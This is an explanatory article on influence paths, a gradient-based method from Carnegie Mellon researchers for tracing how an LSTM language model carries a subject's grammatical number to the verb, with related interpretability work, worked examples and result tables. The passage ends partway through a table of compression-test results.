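# Anupam Datta and colleagues on influence paths: how LSTM and transformer language models track subject-verb agreement

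## The agreement test and what was known about LSTMs before 2020

Influence paths are a way of tracing how one piece of information in a neural network's input reaches its output. Kaiji Lu, Piotr Mardziel, Klas Leino, Matt Fredrikson and Anupam Datta, all at Carnegie Mellon University, introduced them in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models* (2020). They applied the method to a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it, to learn how such a network gets from a noun to the right form of a later verb. In 2021 members of the group extended the method to BERT, which uses the newer transformer design.

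Lu is the first author, but the 2020 paper does not list individual contributions, so its ideas should be credited to the group. Lu did a doctorate in electrical and computer engineering under Datta at Carnegie Mellon from 2017 to 2022. Datta was on the faculty there from 2007 to 2022, according to Snowflake, the data company where he now works.

### The agreement test

An English verb in the present tense matches its subject in number (singular or plural), as in "the boy runs" and "the boys run". Applying this rule can take memory, because other words may come between the subject and the verb. In "the boy near the cars greets", the verb has to match the singular "boy", four words back, rather than the plural "cars" right before it. "Cars" is an attractor, which here means a noun between the subject and verb whose number is opposite to the subject's. In "the boy near the car greets", "car"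 is a helpful noun, because copying the number of the latest noun would still give the right verb.

Linguists often cite agreement as evidence that human language has a hierarchical structure, because the verb agrees with its grammatical subject wherever the subject appears in the sentence. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, used agreement to test neural networks, which have no grammar built in. Any number of words can separate subject and verb, so a model that looks only at the last few words will fail on some sentences, and a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun will be misled by attractors.

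A language model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given the words so far. It learns to do this from raw text, in which nobody has marked the subjects or the plurals. In the agreement test, a researcher feeds the model "the boy near the cars" and compares the probabilities of "greets" and "greet". The model passes if the correct form is more probable, even if some other word is more probable than both.

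Linzen and colleagues began with an easier version of the test. They drew about 1.35 million sentences from Wikipedia and trained a small LSTM directly to predict whether the coming verb was singular or plural. It erred in only 0.83% of cases, but most sentences are short, and the subject often stands next to its verb. Even a version that saw only the common nouns of each sentence erred in just 4.2% of cases. Sentences with attractors are more informative, and the full network's error rate rose to 17.6% on those with four attractors.

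Language models did much worse. When Linzen and colleagues trained an LSTM only to predict the next word, it erred in 6.78% of all cases and did worse than chance on the hardest attractor sentences. A far larger language model from Google erred in 28.5% of sentences with a single attractor. Linzen and colleagues concluded that networks do not learn this kind of rule from next-word prediction alone.

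Gulordava, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018) soon overturned that conclusion in *Colorless green recurrent networks dream hierarchically*. They tuned their LSTMs more carefully, and their English language model performed nearly as well on Linzen's sentences as the network with direct training. They also built a harder test, with at least three words between the two agreeing words. They made nonsense versions of each sentence by swapping its content words for random ones of the same grammatical type, so a model could not find the correct form by knowing that dogs bark and neighbourhoods don't. Their English models chose the correct form in 81.0% of the original sentences and 74.1% of the nonsense ones.

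Lu and colleagues cite this work for "human-level" performance, which slightly overstates the results. Gulordava and colleagues compared their models with people only in Italian, where the models scored 92.1% on the original sentences and the people scored 94.5%. English was the hardest of the four languages they tested.

Their English model is the one Lu and colleagues analyzed. It has two layers of 650 units each. Its training text came from a 90-million-word sample of Wikipedia, and its vocabulary is the 50,000 most frequent words in that sample.

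### What an LSTM cell does with a subject

Each of those 1,300 units is a cell with a memory value, C, which it updates at every word. Two equations describe the update, with t counting the words and ∘ standing for multiplication unit by unit:

C_t = f_t ∘ C_{t−1} + i_t ∘ c̃_t

h_t = o_t ∘ tanh(C_t)

The candidate value c̃, a number between −1 and 1, is the new content that could be added to the memory. The forget, input and output gates (f, i and o) are each a number between 0 and 1. The forget gate sets how much of the old memory stays, and the input gate sets how much of the candidate value goes in. The function tanh then maps the memory to the range from −1 to 1, and the output gate sets how much of the result the cell passes on as h.

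The network recomputes all three gates and the candidate value at each word. The forget gate is f_t = σ(W_f x_t + V_f h_{t−1} + b_f), where x_t is the cell's input at that word, h_{t−1} is the whole layer's output at the previous word, W_f and V_f are learned weights, b_f is a constant, and σ maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. The other gates and the candidate value have formulas of the same form, except that the candidate uses tanh instead of σ.

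Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, worked out what a cell would have to do to carry a subject's number to its verb. In "the boy near the cars greets", for example, −0.9 could represent singular and 0.9 plural (both values are invented).

- At "boy", the forget gate drops to 0 and clears whatever the cell held before. The input gate opens to 1 and lets in the candidate value, so the memory becomes −0.9.
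- At "near", the forget gate sits at 1 and the input gate at 0. The memory stays at −0.9 whatever the candidate value is, and the same goes for "the".
- At "cars", the candidate value is 0.9, and the input gate has to stay shut. If both gates stood at one half, the memory would come to 0.5 × (−0.9) + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0, and the subject's number would be gone.

"Cars" is also the last word before the verb, so the output gate has to open at this step. The cell passes on tanh(−0.9), about −0.72. In the second layer, the output layer multiplies this value by a separate weight for each word in the vocabulary. If the weight for "greets" is negative and the weight for "greet" is positive, the value raises the score of the singular form and lowers that of the plural.

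### Two units out of 1,300

Lakretz and colleagues then looked for cells that behave like this in Gulordava's English model. Sentences from Wikipedia mix many constructions, so they generated their own from templates, filling the slots from short word lists (20 nouns for people, 15 verbs, 5 prepositions and so on). Three of their sets matter most for the later work on influence paths. Simple has nothing between subject and verb ("the boy greets the guy"), nounPP adds a preposition and a second noun ("the boy near the car greets the guy"), and nounPPAdv adds an adverb after that ("the boy near the car kindly greets the guy"). Letters give the number of the subject and then of the second noun (S for singular, P for plural), so "the boy near the cars greets" is SP and "the boys near the car greet" is PS. Each condition has 600 sentences.

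Their main experiment was an ablation, which means replacing an internal value with zero or an average to see which abilities the model loses. They fixed one unit at zero for the whole test, then restored it and moved on to the next. Units 776 and 988, both in the second layer, stood out. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, and a dash means that accuracy fell by less than 10%.

| Set | Condition | Full model | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
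|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | S | 100 | – | – |
| Simple | P | 100 | – | – |
| nounPP | SS | 99.2 | – | – |
| nounPP | SP | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| nounPP | PS | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| nounPP | PP | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| nounPPAdv | SS | 99.5 | – | – |
| nounPPAdv | SP | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
| nounPPAdv | PS | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| nounPPAdv | PP | 99.8 | – | – |

Without unit 988, the model's accuracy fell close to the 50% expected from guessing between two verb forms when a plural noun followed a singular subject. Without unit 776, it fell to 50% when a singular noun followed a plural subject. Removing either unit did not hurt accuracy as much for subjects of the other number, so Lakretz and colleagues called 988 the singular unit and 776 the plural unit. Plots of the two units' gates looked much like the scheme above, except that the input gate did not close fully on the word right after the subject.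 The researchers speculate that this helps with compound nouns, where the second noun sets the number.

Ablating any single unit left short-distance agreement intact, both in the Simple task and in sentences with one or two adverbs before the verb. But accuracy fell when "and" joined the two adverbs, as in "the boy openly and deliberately greets". It dropped from 98.7% to 82% for singular subjects without unit 988, and from 99.3% to 79.2% for plural subjects without unit 776. These sentences have no second noun, so the two units seem to matter for distance as well as for attractors.

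Something else must carry number over short stretches, and Lakretz and colleagues found ten more units in the second layer that hold the number of the latest noun and switch as soon as another noun arrives. Zeroing all ten together hurt the easy sentences more than zeroing random groups of ten did. These units may also be behind many of the model's mistakes, since the singular and plural units usually held the right number even when the model chose the wrong verb. The table fits that reading. An adverb after the attractor makes the sentence longer, yet accuracy goes up, from 87.2% to 91.2% in SP and from 92.0% to 99.2% in PS. (Lu and colleagues later disputed that units 776 and 988 matter only over long distances.)

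Another unit, 1150, tracked sentence structure. Its value rises from the subject onward and drops abruptly after the main verb, even when a relative clause with its own verb comes in between. Its connections to the two number units are among the strongest those units receive. While its value is high, these connections push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, the setting that preserves a stored number and keeps others out. The evidence for unit 1150's role is more indirect than for the number units. It consists of activity plots, connection weights, and the damage from zeroing a whole group of structure-sensitive units at once. Zeroing unit 1150 alone did not cause damage comparable to zeroing either number unit.

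In *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020) extended the finding from English to an Italian model, where a similarly small set of units tracked grammatical gender as well as number. They reasoned that such a small mechanism could hold only one subject at a time. Consistent with this, the Italian model performed below chance on the inner verb when one long dependency was nested inside another.

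### Reading number off the network's state

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) introduced the other main approach, diagnostic classifiers, in *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*. A diagnostic classifier is a small model that researchers train to predict some property, such as the subject's number, from another model's internal values. If it succeeds on new sentences, those values must contain the information in some form.

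In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained such classifiers on Gulordava's English model, one for each type of gate and state in each layer. Number was easiest to read from the second layer's memory values, with 91% accuracy on sentences where the model chose the right verb and 65% on sentences where it chose the wrong one. In the sentences the model got wrong, number was already harder to read at the subject, before any attractor appeared.

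A classifier can pick up information that the network itself never uses, so Giulianelli and colleagues tested whether the model used the information their classifier detected. They stopped the model just after the subject, adjusted its internal values so that the classifier's output moved towards the correct grammatical number, and let the model continue. Accuracy on Gulordava's original sentences rose from 78.1% to 85.4%. This is decent evidence that the model uses that information, though the method isn't a way to build a better language model because the adjustment requires knowing the right answer.

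Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, used a third method on the same model. They split every internal value into a part that comes from a chosen word and a part that does not, and carried both parts through the LSTM equations to the verb. Plural verbs depended heavily on the subject, and singular verbs much less, because the model defaults to the singular. When Jumelet and colleagues kept only the contribution of the constants in the gate formulas (b_f and its counterparts), the model chose the correct verb in 98.8% of SP sentences and in none of the PS ones. Frequency does not explain this preference for the singular, because the plural forms of the test verbs were over five times as common as the singular forms in the training text.

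None of this work traced the full route from subject to verb, word by word. Zeroing a unit removes its effect throughout the sentence, so the loss in accuracy cannot show at which word, or through which gate, the unit mattered. A classifier shows that grammatical number is present at some point, but not how it got there. Jumelet and colleagues followed a word's contribution through time, but their method produced only one score per word. Lakretz and colleagues got closest with their gate plots, but their account starts in the second layer, and they did not measure how much of the verb choice depends on the mechanism they describe. Lu and colleagues objected that earlier explanations "do not explicitly identify the exact temporal trajectory" from the subject's number to the verb's. They took the gradient of the verb's score with respect to the subject and divided it among all the routes through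 the network.

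## How an influence path is calculated

The gradient of an output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when the input changes slightly. If the gradient is 3, raising the input by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.03. Lu and colleagues took their way of using gradients from *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018), a paper on image recognition. Three of its five authors, including Datta, also worked on the LSTM paper.

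### Influence and attribution

To use the 2018 measure, a researcher chooses a quantity of interest, the output number to explain. It could be a network's score for "sports car", or that score minus its score for "convertible". Explaining the difference shows what makes the network prefer one label to the other. The researcher also chooses a distribution of interest, the set of inputs over which to average the gradient, such as one photograph or all photographs of cats.

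The measure works at any layer. Leino and colleagues cut the network in two. The first part, h, turns an input x into internal values z, and the second part, g, turns z into the quantity of interest. The influence of one internal value z_j, with inputs drawn from the distribution P, is the expected gradient:

χ_j = E_{x∼P} [ ∂g/∂z_j at z = h(x) ]

If the cut is at the start of the network, z is the input itself. Leino and colleagues proved that, for inputs, this is the only measure that meets three conditions: an input's influence in a linear model equals its coefficient, only the network's behavior on the chosen distribution counts, and common inputs weigh more than rare ones. The quantity of interest comes from *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence* (2016), in which Datta, Sen and Zick replaced an input with a random value and measured how much the quantity changed.

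One choice of distribution leads to integrated gradients, a widely used method from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It compares the real input x with a neutral input x′, such as a black image. The distribution is the interpolation line, meaning all the inputs on the straight line from x′ to x, equally weighted. Multiplying the influence by the distance that the input has moved gives its attribution:

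attribution_i = (x_i − x′_i) × (average of ∂F/∂x_i along the interpolation line)

Sundararajan and colleagues show why the gradient at the real input is not enough, using the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the neutral input is 0 and the real input is 2, the output changes by 1, but the gradient at 2 is zero. Along the line from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The influence is the average gradient, 0.5, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, the full change in the output. In general, the attributions of all the inputs add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property known as completeness.

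### From a noun's number to a verb's score

For agreement, Lu and colleagues take as their quantity of interest the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one:

q = s(correct verb) − s(wrong verb)

After "the boys near the car", q is the score of "greet" minus the score of "greets", and the model passes the test if q is positive. In preliminary experiments, Datta and colleagues also compared all the words of the correct grammatical number with all the words of the wrong number, and saw no meaningful change.

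English has no noun that is neither singular nor plural, so the neutral input uses an average of embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. The neutral version of "boys" is (boy + boys)/2, the midpoint between the embeddings of "boy" and "boys". Every other word in the sentence stays the same. The interpolation line runs from the sentence with the midpoint noun to the real sentence, so only the difference between "boy" and "boys" varies along it. That difference is mostly grammatical number, since both forms refer to the same kind of person.

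Writing w for the real sentence and w⁰ for the neutral one, the attribution is α = (w − w⁰) χ, and completeness says that

Σ α_i = q(w) − q(w⁰)

where i runs over the components of the embedding. The paper prints this equation with χ in place of α. That cannot be right in general: in the flat-function example above, the influence is 0.5 and the change in output is 1. The paper's recipe for estimating χ from n points on the line also leaves out the division by n. Both look like slips of notation, since the surrounding text describes the calculation correctly. For integrated gradients in general, Sundararajan and colleagues found between 20 and 300 runs of the network sufficient.

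A model can choose the wrong verb even when the attribution is positive. If q rises from −3 to −1 as the noun goes from neutral to plural, the noun's number has raised q by 2, but q is still negative, so the model chooses the wrong verb.

### Dividing the influence by route

So far the method gives a single total for the noun's influence. To divide this total among paths, Lu and colleagues treat the network as a graph, with internal values as nodes and an arrow wherever one value feeds directly into another. They then use the chain rule of calculus to calculate the share for each path from noun to verb.

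A toy network with two routes shows how. Let x stand for the noun's number, going from 0 (neutral) to 1 (plural). It feeds a candidate value g = 2x and a gate o = 0.5 + 0.1x, and the output is their product, q = g·o. (A real candidate value could not exceed 1.)

- Through g, the two derivatives are ∂g/∂x = 2 and ∂q/∂g = o. Their product is 2 × (0.5 + 0.1x) = 1 + 0.2x, which averages 1.1 as x goes from 0 to 1.
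- Through o, the derivatives are ∂o/∂x = 0.1 and ∂q/∂o = g. Their product is 0.1 × 2x = 0.2x, which averages 0.1.

The total is 1.2, which matches the rise in q from 0 to 1.2. Nearly all of the effect passes through the candidate value, and the gate mainly scales it. Influence and attribution are equal here because x changes by exactly 1.

The general rule is the same. For a source s and a target t,

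χ_s = Σ_p E_{x∼D} [ Π ∂n₂/∂n₁ ]

where D is the distribution of interest, the sum runs over every route p from s to t, and the product runs over every arrow n₁ → n₂ on that route. Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2023), in *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability*, trace the underlying identity to a 1974 paper by Friedrich Bauer on rounding errors. What Lu and colleagues add is the average over a distribution built around one grammatical concept, and the use of the separate terms as an explanation.

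The closest forerunner is conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018) defined in *How Important Is a Neuron?* as the part of an input's attribution that flows through one hidden unit. They objected that the 2018 influence measure of Leino and colleagues can give a unit the wrong sign. Suppose a network computes y = −x and then outputs y unchanged. Raising x from 0 to 1 lowers the output from 0 to −1, but the gradient of the output with respect to y is +1. Leino and colleagues replied that influence and attribution answer different questions, and that they saw no reason for an influence measure to satisfy completeness, the requirement that the shares add up to the whole. The LSTM paper in effect follows conductance. It requires the routes' shares to add up to the whole, and because each product starts at the input, the route through y gets −1.

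In an LSTM, many of these derivatives are gate values. For example, the derivative along the direct link from a cell's old memory to its new one is the forget gate. If a route stays in a cell's memory for three words and the forget gate is 0.9 at each, the route keeps 0.9³, or about 73%, of its influence. If a route enters the memory through the candidate value, its influence is also multiplied by the input gate. A unit that stores grammatical number as Lakretz and colleagues described, with its input gate open at the subject and its forget gate near 1 afterwards, should therefore lie on a route with a lot of influence.

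### Why there are so many routes

Within one layer and one word, the input can reach the layer's output h by four routes. Three go through the forget gate, the input gate or the candidate value, which all feed the memory. The fourth goes through the output gate and skips the memory. Two layers give 4 × 4 = 16 routes.

With more words, routes can also pass from one word to the next, through either a layer's memory or its output. We can count all the routes one word at a time, starting from the subject. Let c⁰ and h⁰ be the number of routes from the subject to the first layer's memory and output, c¹ and h¹ the same for the second layer, and u the number that reach the second layer's gates. "Old" means the previous word's count.

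- c⁰ = old c⁰ + 3 × old h⁰
- h⁰ = c⁰ + old h⁰
- u = h⁰ + old h¹
- c¹ = old c¹ + 3u
- h¹ = c¹ + u

At the subject, the noun is the only source, so c⁰ = 3 and h⁰ = 4. The table's last column is the total number of routes to the verb's score. The word count includes the subject and everything up to the verb.

| Words | c⁰ | h⁰ | u | c¹ | h¹ (all routes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 16 |
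| 2 | 15 | 19 | 35 | 117 | 152 |
| 3 | 72 | 91 | 243 | 846 | 1,089 |
| 4 | 345 | 436 | 1,525 | 5,421 | 6,946 |
| 5 | 1,653 | 2,089 | 9,035 | 32,526 | 41,561 |

These match the totals that Lu and colleagues report: 16 for "the boy greets", 6,946 for "the boy near the car greets", and 41,561 when "kindly" is added before the verb. The 152 is the total for paths from "car" in that last sentence, where only "kindly" separates it from the verb. None of their reported cases spans three words. Over this range, each extra word multiplies the total by roughly six to ten.

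These routes all run between whole gates, and each gate is a list of 650 numbers, one per unit. Splitting every gate into single units would create too many routes to search, since the link from the first layer's output to the second layer's candidate values alone joins 650 × 650 = 422,500 pairs of units. Lu and colleagues therefore search in two stages. They first compute the attribution of every gate-level route and pick the route with the largest, which they call the primary path. They then split only the part of that path that runs through the second layer's memory. Each unit's memory there feeds directly into only its own next value, so the split gives 650 routes, one per unit.

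This shortcut can miss strong routes. A gate-level route's share is the sum of the contributions of all the unit-level routes inside it, and those can cancel out. Two strong routes worth +10 and −9 would look like one weak route worth +1, so the second stage would skip them. It would also miss units that matter only on gate-level routes that weren't selected.

Du and colleagues find the strongest route without listing every route. They replace the additions in the standard algorithm for computing gradients with a maximum, which yields the top route in time proportional to the number of arrows in the graph. But their version ranks routes for one input at a time, so it would not directly find the route with the highest average along an interpolation line.

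### Is it a causal account?

Lu and colleagues call influence paths "a causal account" of how the network uses a concept. They consider an input influential if changing it alone changes the outcome. The 2016 work on input influence applies this test literally. In its main example, a moving company's hiring system accepts 20% of the women who apply. Datta and colleagues imagine replacing each woman's recorded gender with a random value, which doesn't change the result. Doing the same with weight-lifting ability raises the women's hiring by 20%, so the system relies on lifting ability and ignores gender.

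A gradient doesn't involve this kind of replacement. As Du and colleagues put it, it gives the best straight-line guess about what a small change in the input would do. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives integrated gradients a precise causal meaning, beyond mere correlation, as the average effect of tiny increases in one value at points along the line, with everything else held still. Completeness then relates the total to a finite change. According to *Causal Abstraction* (2023), integrated gradients can also reproduce the effect of swapping one internal value for another if the swapped-in value is used as the neutral one.

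The agreement measure comes close to such a swap. Suppose the score of "greet" minus the score of "greets", called d, is −3 after "boy", −1 after the midpoint noun and 4 after "boys" (these scores are invented). In the singular sentence "greets" is correct, so q rises from 1 at the midpoint to 3 at "boy", and the attribution is 2. In the plural sentence q rises from −1 at the midpoint to 4 at "boys", and the attribution is 5. The attributions add up to 7, which is the change in d when "boy" is replaced with "boys", because the midpoint's value cancels. The split between them still depends on the midpoint, so comparisons between singular and plural subjects need more caution than the sum does.

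The shares of individual routes are harder to justify. In the toy network, freezing the gate at its neutral value of 0.5 while the candidate value changes raises q by 1.0. Freezing the gate at its final value of 0.6 instead raises q by 1.2. The route through the candidate value is assigned 1.1, which neither experiment would produce. Because q is a product, part of the rise belongs to both factors jointly, and averaging along the line is one sensible way to divide it. The result also depends on the starting point. If the neutral x were −1 rather than 0, the candidate route would carry 2.0 and the gate route nothing, even though the network is the same.

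The choice of neutral noun therefore matters. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the midpoint will typically not correspond to any English word, but defend it by citing earlier findings that adding and subtracting embeddings preserves meaning. Still, the network was not trained on these in-between nouns. Leino and colleagues had themselves warned that a deep network's behavior away from its normal inputs is "unpredictable", and they criticized integrated gradients for not guarding against this. For BERT, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT*, chose a different neutral input, the embedding of the marker that stands for a hidden word. A noun's attribution then covers everything the noun contributes to the verb choice, not just its number.

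The straight line is also a choice. Sundararajan and colleagues show that curved lines between the same two inputs also give complete attributions but divide the credit differently among the inputs. They prefer the straight line because only it guarantees equal credit to inputs that play interchangeable roles. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists several sets of axioms that all lead to the straight line, but notes that each proof fixes the type of method and the line in advance. A straight line can also cross regions where the gradient is close to zero, which add little to the score. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found such regions over the first and last fifths of the line for a connection in a transformer. Letting the line bend to avoid them made the circuits they found up to 17.7% more faithful to the full model. The same problem could occur in LSTMs, whose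 gates flatten out near 0 and 1.

The alternative is to intervene on the network directly, but *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) explains that this takes a separate run of the network for each component, and that a complete account of n interacting components takes 2ⁿ runs. For twenty components, that is more than a million. Gradients cover all the components at once, but they may approximate the causal effect unreliably.

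Lu and colleagues have two theoretical defenses, completeness and averaging gradients along the line, which catches effects that a single gradient would miss. These are good reasons to call the noun's total attribution causal, but they do not establish that the path with the largest share could produce agreement by itself. That claim depends largely on the separate ablation check, in which the researchers hold the rest of the network at average values.

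## What the paths showed in the LSTM

Lu and colleagues calculated influence paths for Gulordava's English model on template sentences from Lakretz and colleagues. In every set they tested, the primary path (the route with the most attribution) had the same shape and differed only in length, which depended on the number of words between subject and verb.

### From "boys" to "greet"

In "the boys near the car greet", the primary path has these steps:

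1. The embedding of "boys" feeds the first layer's candidate value.
2. The candidate value enters the first layer's memory, which feeds that layer's output.
3. The first layer's output feeds the second layer's candidate value, which enters the second layer's memory.
4. The memory passes straight from "boys" to "near", to "the" and to "car".
5. At "car", the memory feeds the second layer's output, which sets the scores of "greet" and "greets".

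The first three steps all take place at the word "boys". The subject's number is in the second layer's memory before the network reads "near", and from then until the verb only the forget gates scale it. Many of the other routes are less direct. For example, the number can stay in the first layer's memory until the network reads "the", and cross to the second layer there.

This amounts to storing one bit, because grammatical number has two values. The network can write the value at the subject, keep it, and read it at the verb. The candidate value is suited to this because it ranges from −1 to 1. A gate ranges only from 0 to 1, so it can strengthen or weaken what passes through it but can't turn support for "greet" into support for "greets".

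### How much of the influence it carries

Lu and colleagues use two measures. The first is the primary path's share of positive attribution, which is its fraction of the total attribution of all routes that favor the correct verb. The second, which they call a t-value (unrelated to the t-test in statistics), is the probability that the primary path has more attribution than a randomly chosen route on a randomly chosen sentence.

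| Set | Routes | Share, singular subject | Share, plural subject | t-value, singular | t-value, plural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 16 | 47% | 33% | 1.0 | 0.93 |
| nounPP | 6,946 | 10% | 5% | 1.0 | 0.91–0.92 |
| nounPPAdv | 41,561 | 7% | 3% | 1.0 | 0.92–0.93 |

On this basis, they describe agreement as "concentrated primarily on a single path". The primary path's 3% in the bottom row is large for one route among 41,561, roughly 1,250 times the share it would have if all routes had equal shares. But the other routes in that row have 97% of the positive attribution, and even in the Simple set, with only 16 routes, the primary path has less than half. The primary path is the largest single route by these figures, but they don't support the paper's closing remark that the other routes are "insignificant as compared to the primary path".

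The path could be more important than its share of the positive attribution suggests, because routes with negative attribution cancel part of the positive total. For example, if the positive routes add up to 10 and the negative ones to −8, a route worth 1 has 10% of the positive attribution but half of the net effect. The paper does not report net totals, so we can't tell how much this matters.

In nounPP, a t-value of 0.91 means that, on average, about 625 of the other 6,945 routes have more attribution than the primary path. The average does not show why. Several hundred routes may outrank the primary path on most sentences. Or the primary path may rank first on most sentences but have negative attribution on a few, where thousands of routes with almost no influence would rank above it.

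The path's share is larger for singular subjects. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because plural verb forms are more common in English, so the model already favors the plural and a less concentrated signal is enough. That conflicts with the singular default that Jumelet and colleagues found in this network. The constants in its output layer favor plural verbs on average, as word frequency would suggest, but those in the gates usually outweigh them. Lakretz and colleagues also found evidence of a singular default in Italian models. They trained 19 more networks from different random starting points and removed number units one after another from all 20. With a plural subject and a singular second noun, average accuracy fell to around 10%, so the damaged networks nearly always chose the singular.

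A singular default doesn't explain the difference in shares either, because the share measures how concentrated the influence is, not how large. A plural subject could have more total influence and still spread it over more paths.

### What an attractor adds

Lu and colleagues traced the second noun by varying its number instead of the subject's, keeping the same quantity of interest. Like the subject's main route, the second noun's goes through the candidate values of both layers and then stays in the second layer's memory until the verb. The table shows how often the second noun's number favors the correct verb, and how much of the noun's positive or negative attribution the main route carries.

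| Set | Condition | Second noun | Favors the correct verb | Main route's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nounPP | SS | helpful | 82% of sentences | 31% of positive |
| nounPP | PP | helpful | 95% | 31% of positive |
| nounPP | SP | attractor | 23% | 24% of negative |
| nounPP | PS | attractor | 6% | 28% of negative |
| nounPPAdv | SS | helpful | 92% | 9% of positive |
| nounPPAdv | PP | helpful | 83% | 7% of positive |
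| nounPPAdv | SP | attractor | 32% | 9% of negative |
| nounPPAdv | PS | attractor | 32% | 4% of negative |

A second noun usually moves the scores towards verbs of its own number, though grammatically it should have no effect. This helps when the noun matches the subject in number and hurts when it doesn't.

Lu and colleagues argue that attractors cause errors by competing with the subject, rather than by erasing what the network had stored about it. Their evidence is that the primary path's share of the subject's attribution is the same with an attractor as with a helpful noun (10% in both SS and SP, for example, and 5% in both PS and PP). In an invented example, if the subject's number raises q by 4 and the attractor's lowers it by 1, the model should still choose the right verb. If the attractor's number lowers q by 5 instead, the model could choose the wrong one.

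Equal shares are weaker evidence than they seem, because a share would stay the same if all of the subject's paths weakened by the same proportion. But the subject's total attribution is positive in essentially every sentence, with or without an attractor. Competition also fits the finding that Lakretz's two number units usually encode the subject's number even when the model picks the wrong verb.

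### The same two units, with a different role

When Lu and colleagues split the primary path among the second layer's 650 units, two of them, numbered 125 and 337, consistently had the most attribution. They are the plural and singular units that Lakretz and colleagues had found by ablation. Lakretz's numbering runs through both layers, so the second layer starts at 651, while Lu's starts at 0 within the layer. Unit 776 is therefore neuron 125, and unit 988 is neuron 337. (The 2020 paper lists the two pairs in swapped order.)

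There are 210,925 possible pairs among 650 units, so the match is very unlikely to be luck. Methods of this kind also don't always agree. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) used two attribution methods to find circuits in transformers, which are small sets of components responsible for a behavior. Of the individual neurons that either method picked for a task, only 16% were in both circuits.

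The two groups disagree about when the units matter. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that each unit handles long-distance agreement for subjects of one number, because removing it did little damage in other cases. Lu and colleagues found both units influential for singular and plural subjects, with t-values from 0.97 to 1.0 against the other units. They also found this in the Simple set, where the verb comes right after the subject, and called the two units "the only neurons important for short-term number agreement".

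They explain the first disagreement by arguing that zero is not a neutral value. Ablating a unit by setting it to zero assumes that zero stands for neither singular nor plural, which may not be true in this network. In a later paper, Lakretz and colleagues describe the two English units as "uni-polar", each specialized for one grammatical number, whereas the main Italian unit has negative values for singular and positive ones for plural.

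Suppose, for example, that the singular unit holds −2 after a singular subject, 0 after a plural one and −1 after the neutral midpoint, and that negative values favor "greets".

- In a singular sentence, setting the unit to zero removes −2 and makes the subject look plural.
- In a plural sentence, the unit is already at zero, so the ablation changes nothing.
- The path calculation compares the plural noun with the midpoint. The unit moves from −1 to 0, which takes away support for "greets", so it gets positive attribution in the plural sentence too.

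Both results would then be correct. The unit would respond to either number, but zeroing it could only do damage in singular sentences.

Later work on transformers supports the general point that the choice of zero can matter. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared setting agreement units to zero with setting them to an average. The accuracy drops from the two methods had correlations of 0.988 or higher in five model families whose average activations are close to zero, but only 0.541 in GPT-2, whose averages are often far from zero. However, Li and Subramani repeated their ablations with averages and reached the same conclusions. For the LSTM, neither group reports the obvious check of setting units 776 and 988 to their averages one at a time.

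A simpler explanation for the disagreement about distance is that a unit can be influential without being necessary. Accuracy depends only on whether q is positive. If one unit contributes 2 to q and several others contribute 3 between them, removing the first leaves q at 3, and the model still chooses the right verb. Lakretz and colleagues found this kind of backup in the ten short-range units, and describe grammatical number as "redundantly encoded".

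The phrase "the only neurons" is too strong, because Lu and colleagues split only the primary path by unit. In the Simple set, more than half of the positive attribution lies on other paths, which may run through other units. They also class ablation as an "association-based" method, which is odd because ablation intervenes on the network.

Attractors may also reach the two units. On the second noun's main route, both have t-values between 0.01 and 0.41 when that noun is an attractor, so they tend to rank among the units that count most against the correct verb. This seems to conflict with Lakretz's account, in which the input gates block the second noun. But a t-value gives only a unit's rank, and even a small leak through a nearly closed gate could be enough to give a unit that rank.

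### Keeping and cutting the paths

Lu and colleagues used a compression test to check whether the primary path is enough for the model to choose the correct verb. They let the model compute the candidate values at the subject in both layers as usual, but fixed every other gate and candidate value at its average over all the sentences. The subject could then affect the verb only through the primary path. In the reverse test, they fixed only those two candidate values. They did the same for the second noun. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs.

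| Set | Condition | Full model | Only the subject's path | Without the subject's path | Without the second noun's path | Without either path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nounPP | SS | 95 | 71 | 77 | 95 | 66 |
| nounPP | SP | 74 | 75 | 36 | 94 | 64 |
| nounPP | PS | 80 | 69 | 24 | 92 | 34 |
| nounPP | PP | 97 | 68 | 66 | 91 | 39 |
| nounPP | mean | 87 | 70 | 51 | 93 | 51 |
| nounPPAdv | SS | 100 | 56 | 86 | 98 | 70 |
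| nounPPAdv | SP | 88 | 60 | 43 | 99 | 70 |
| nounPPAdv | PS | 96 | 79 | 22 | 98 | 38 |
| nounPPAdv | PP | 100 | 83 | 67 | 98 | 39 |
| nounPPAdv | mean | 96 | 69 | 55 | 99 | 54 |

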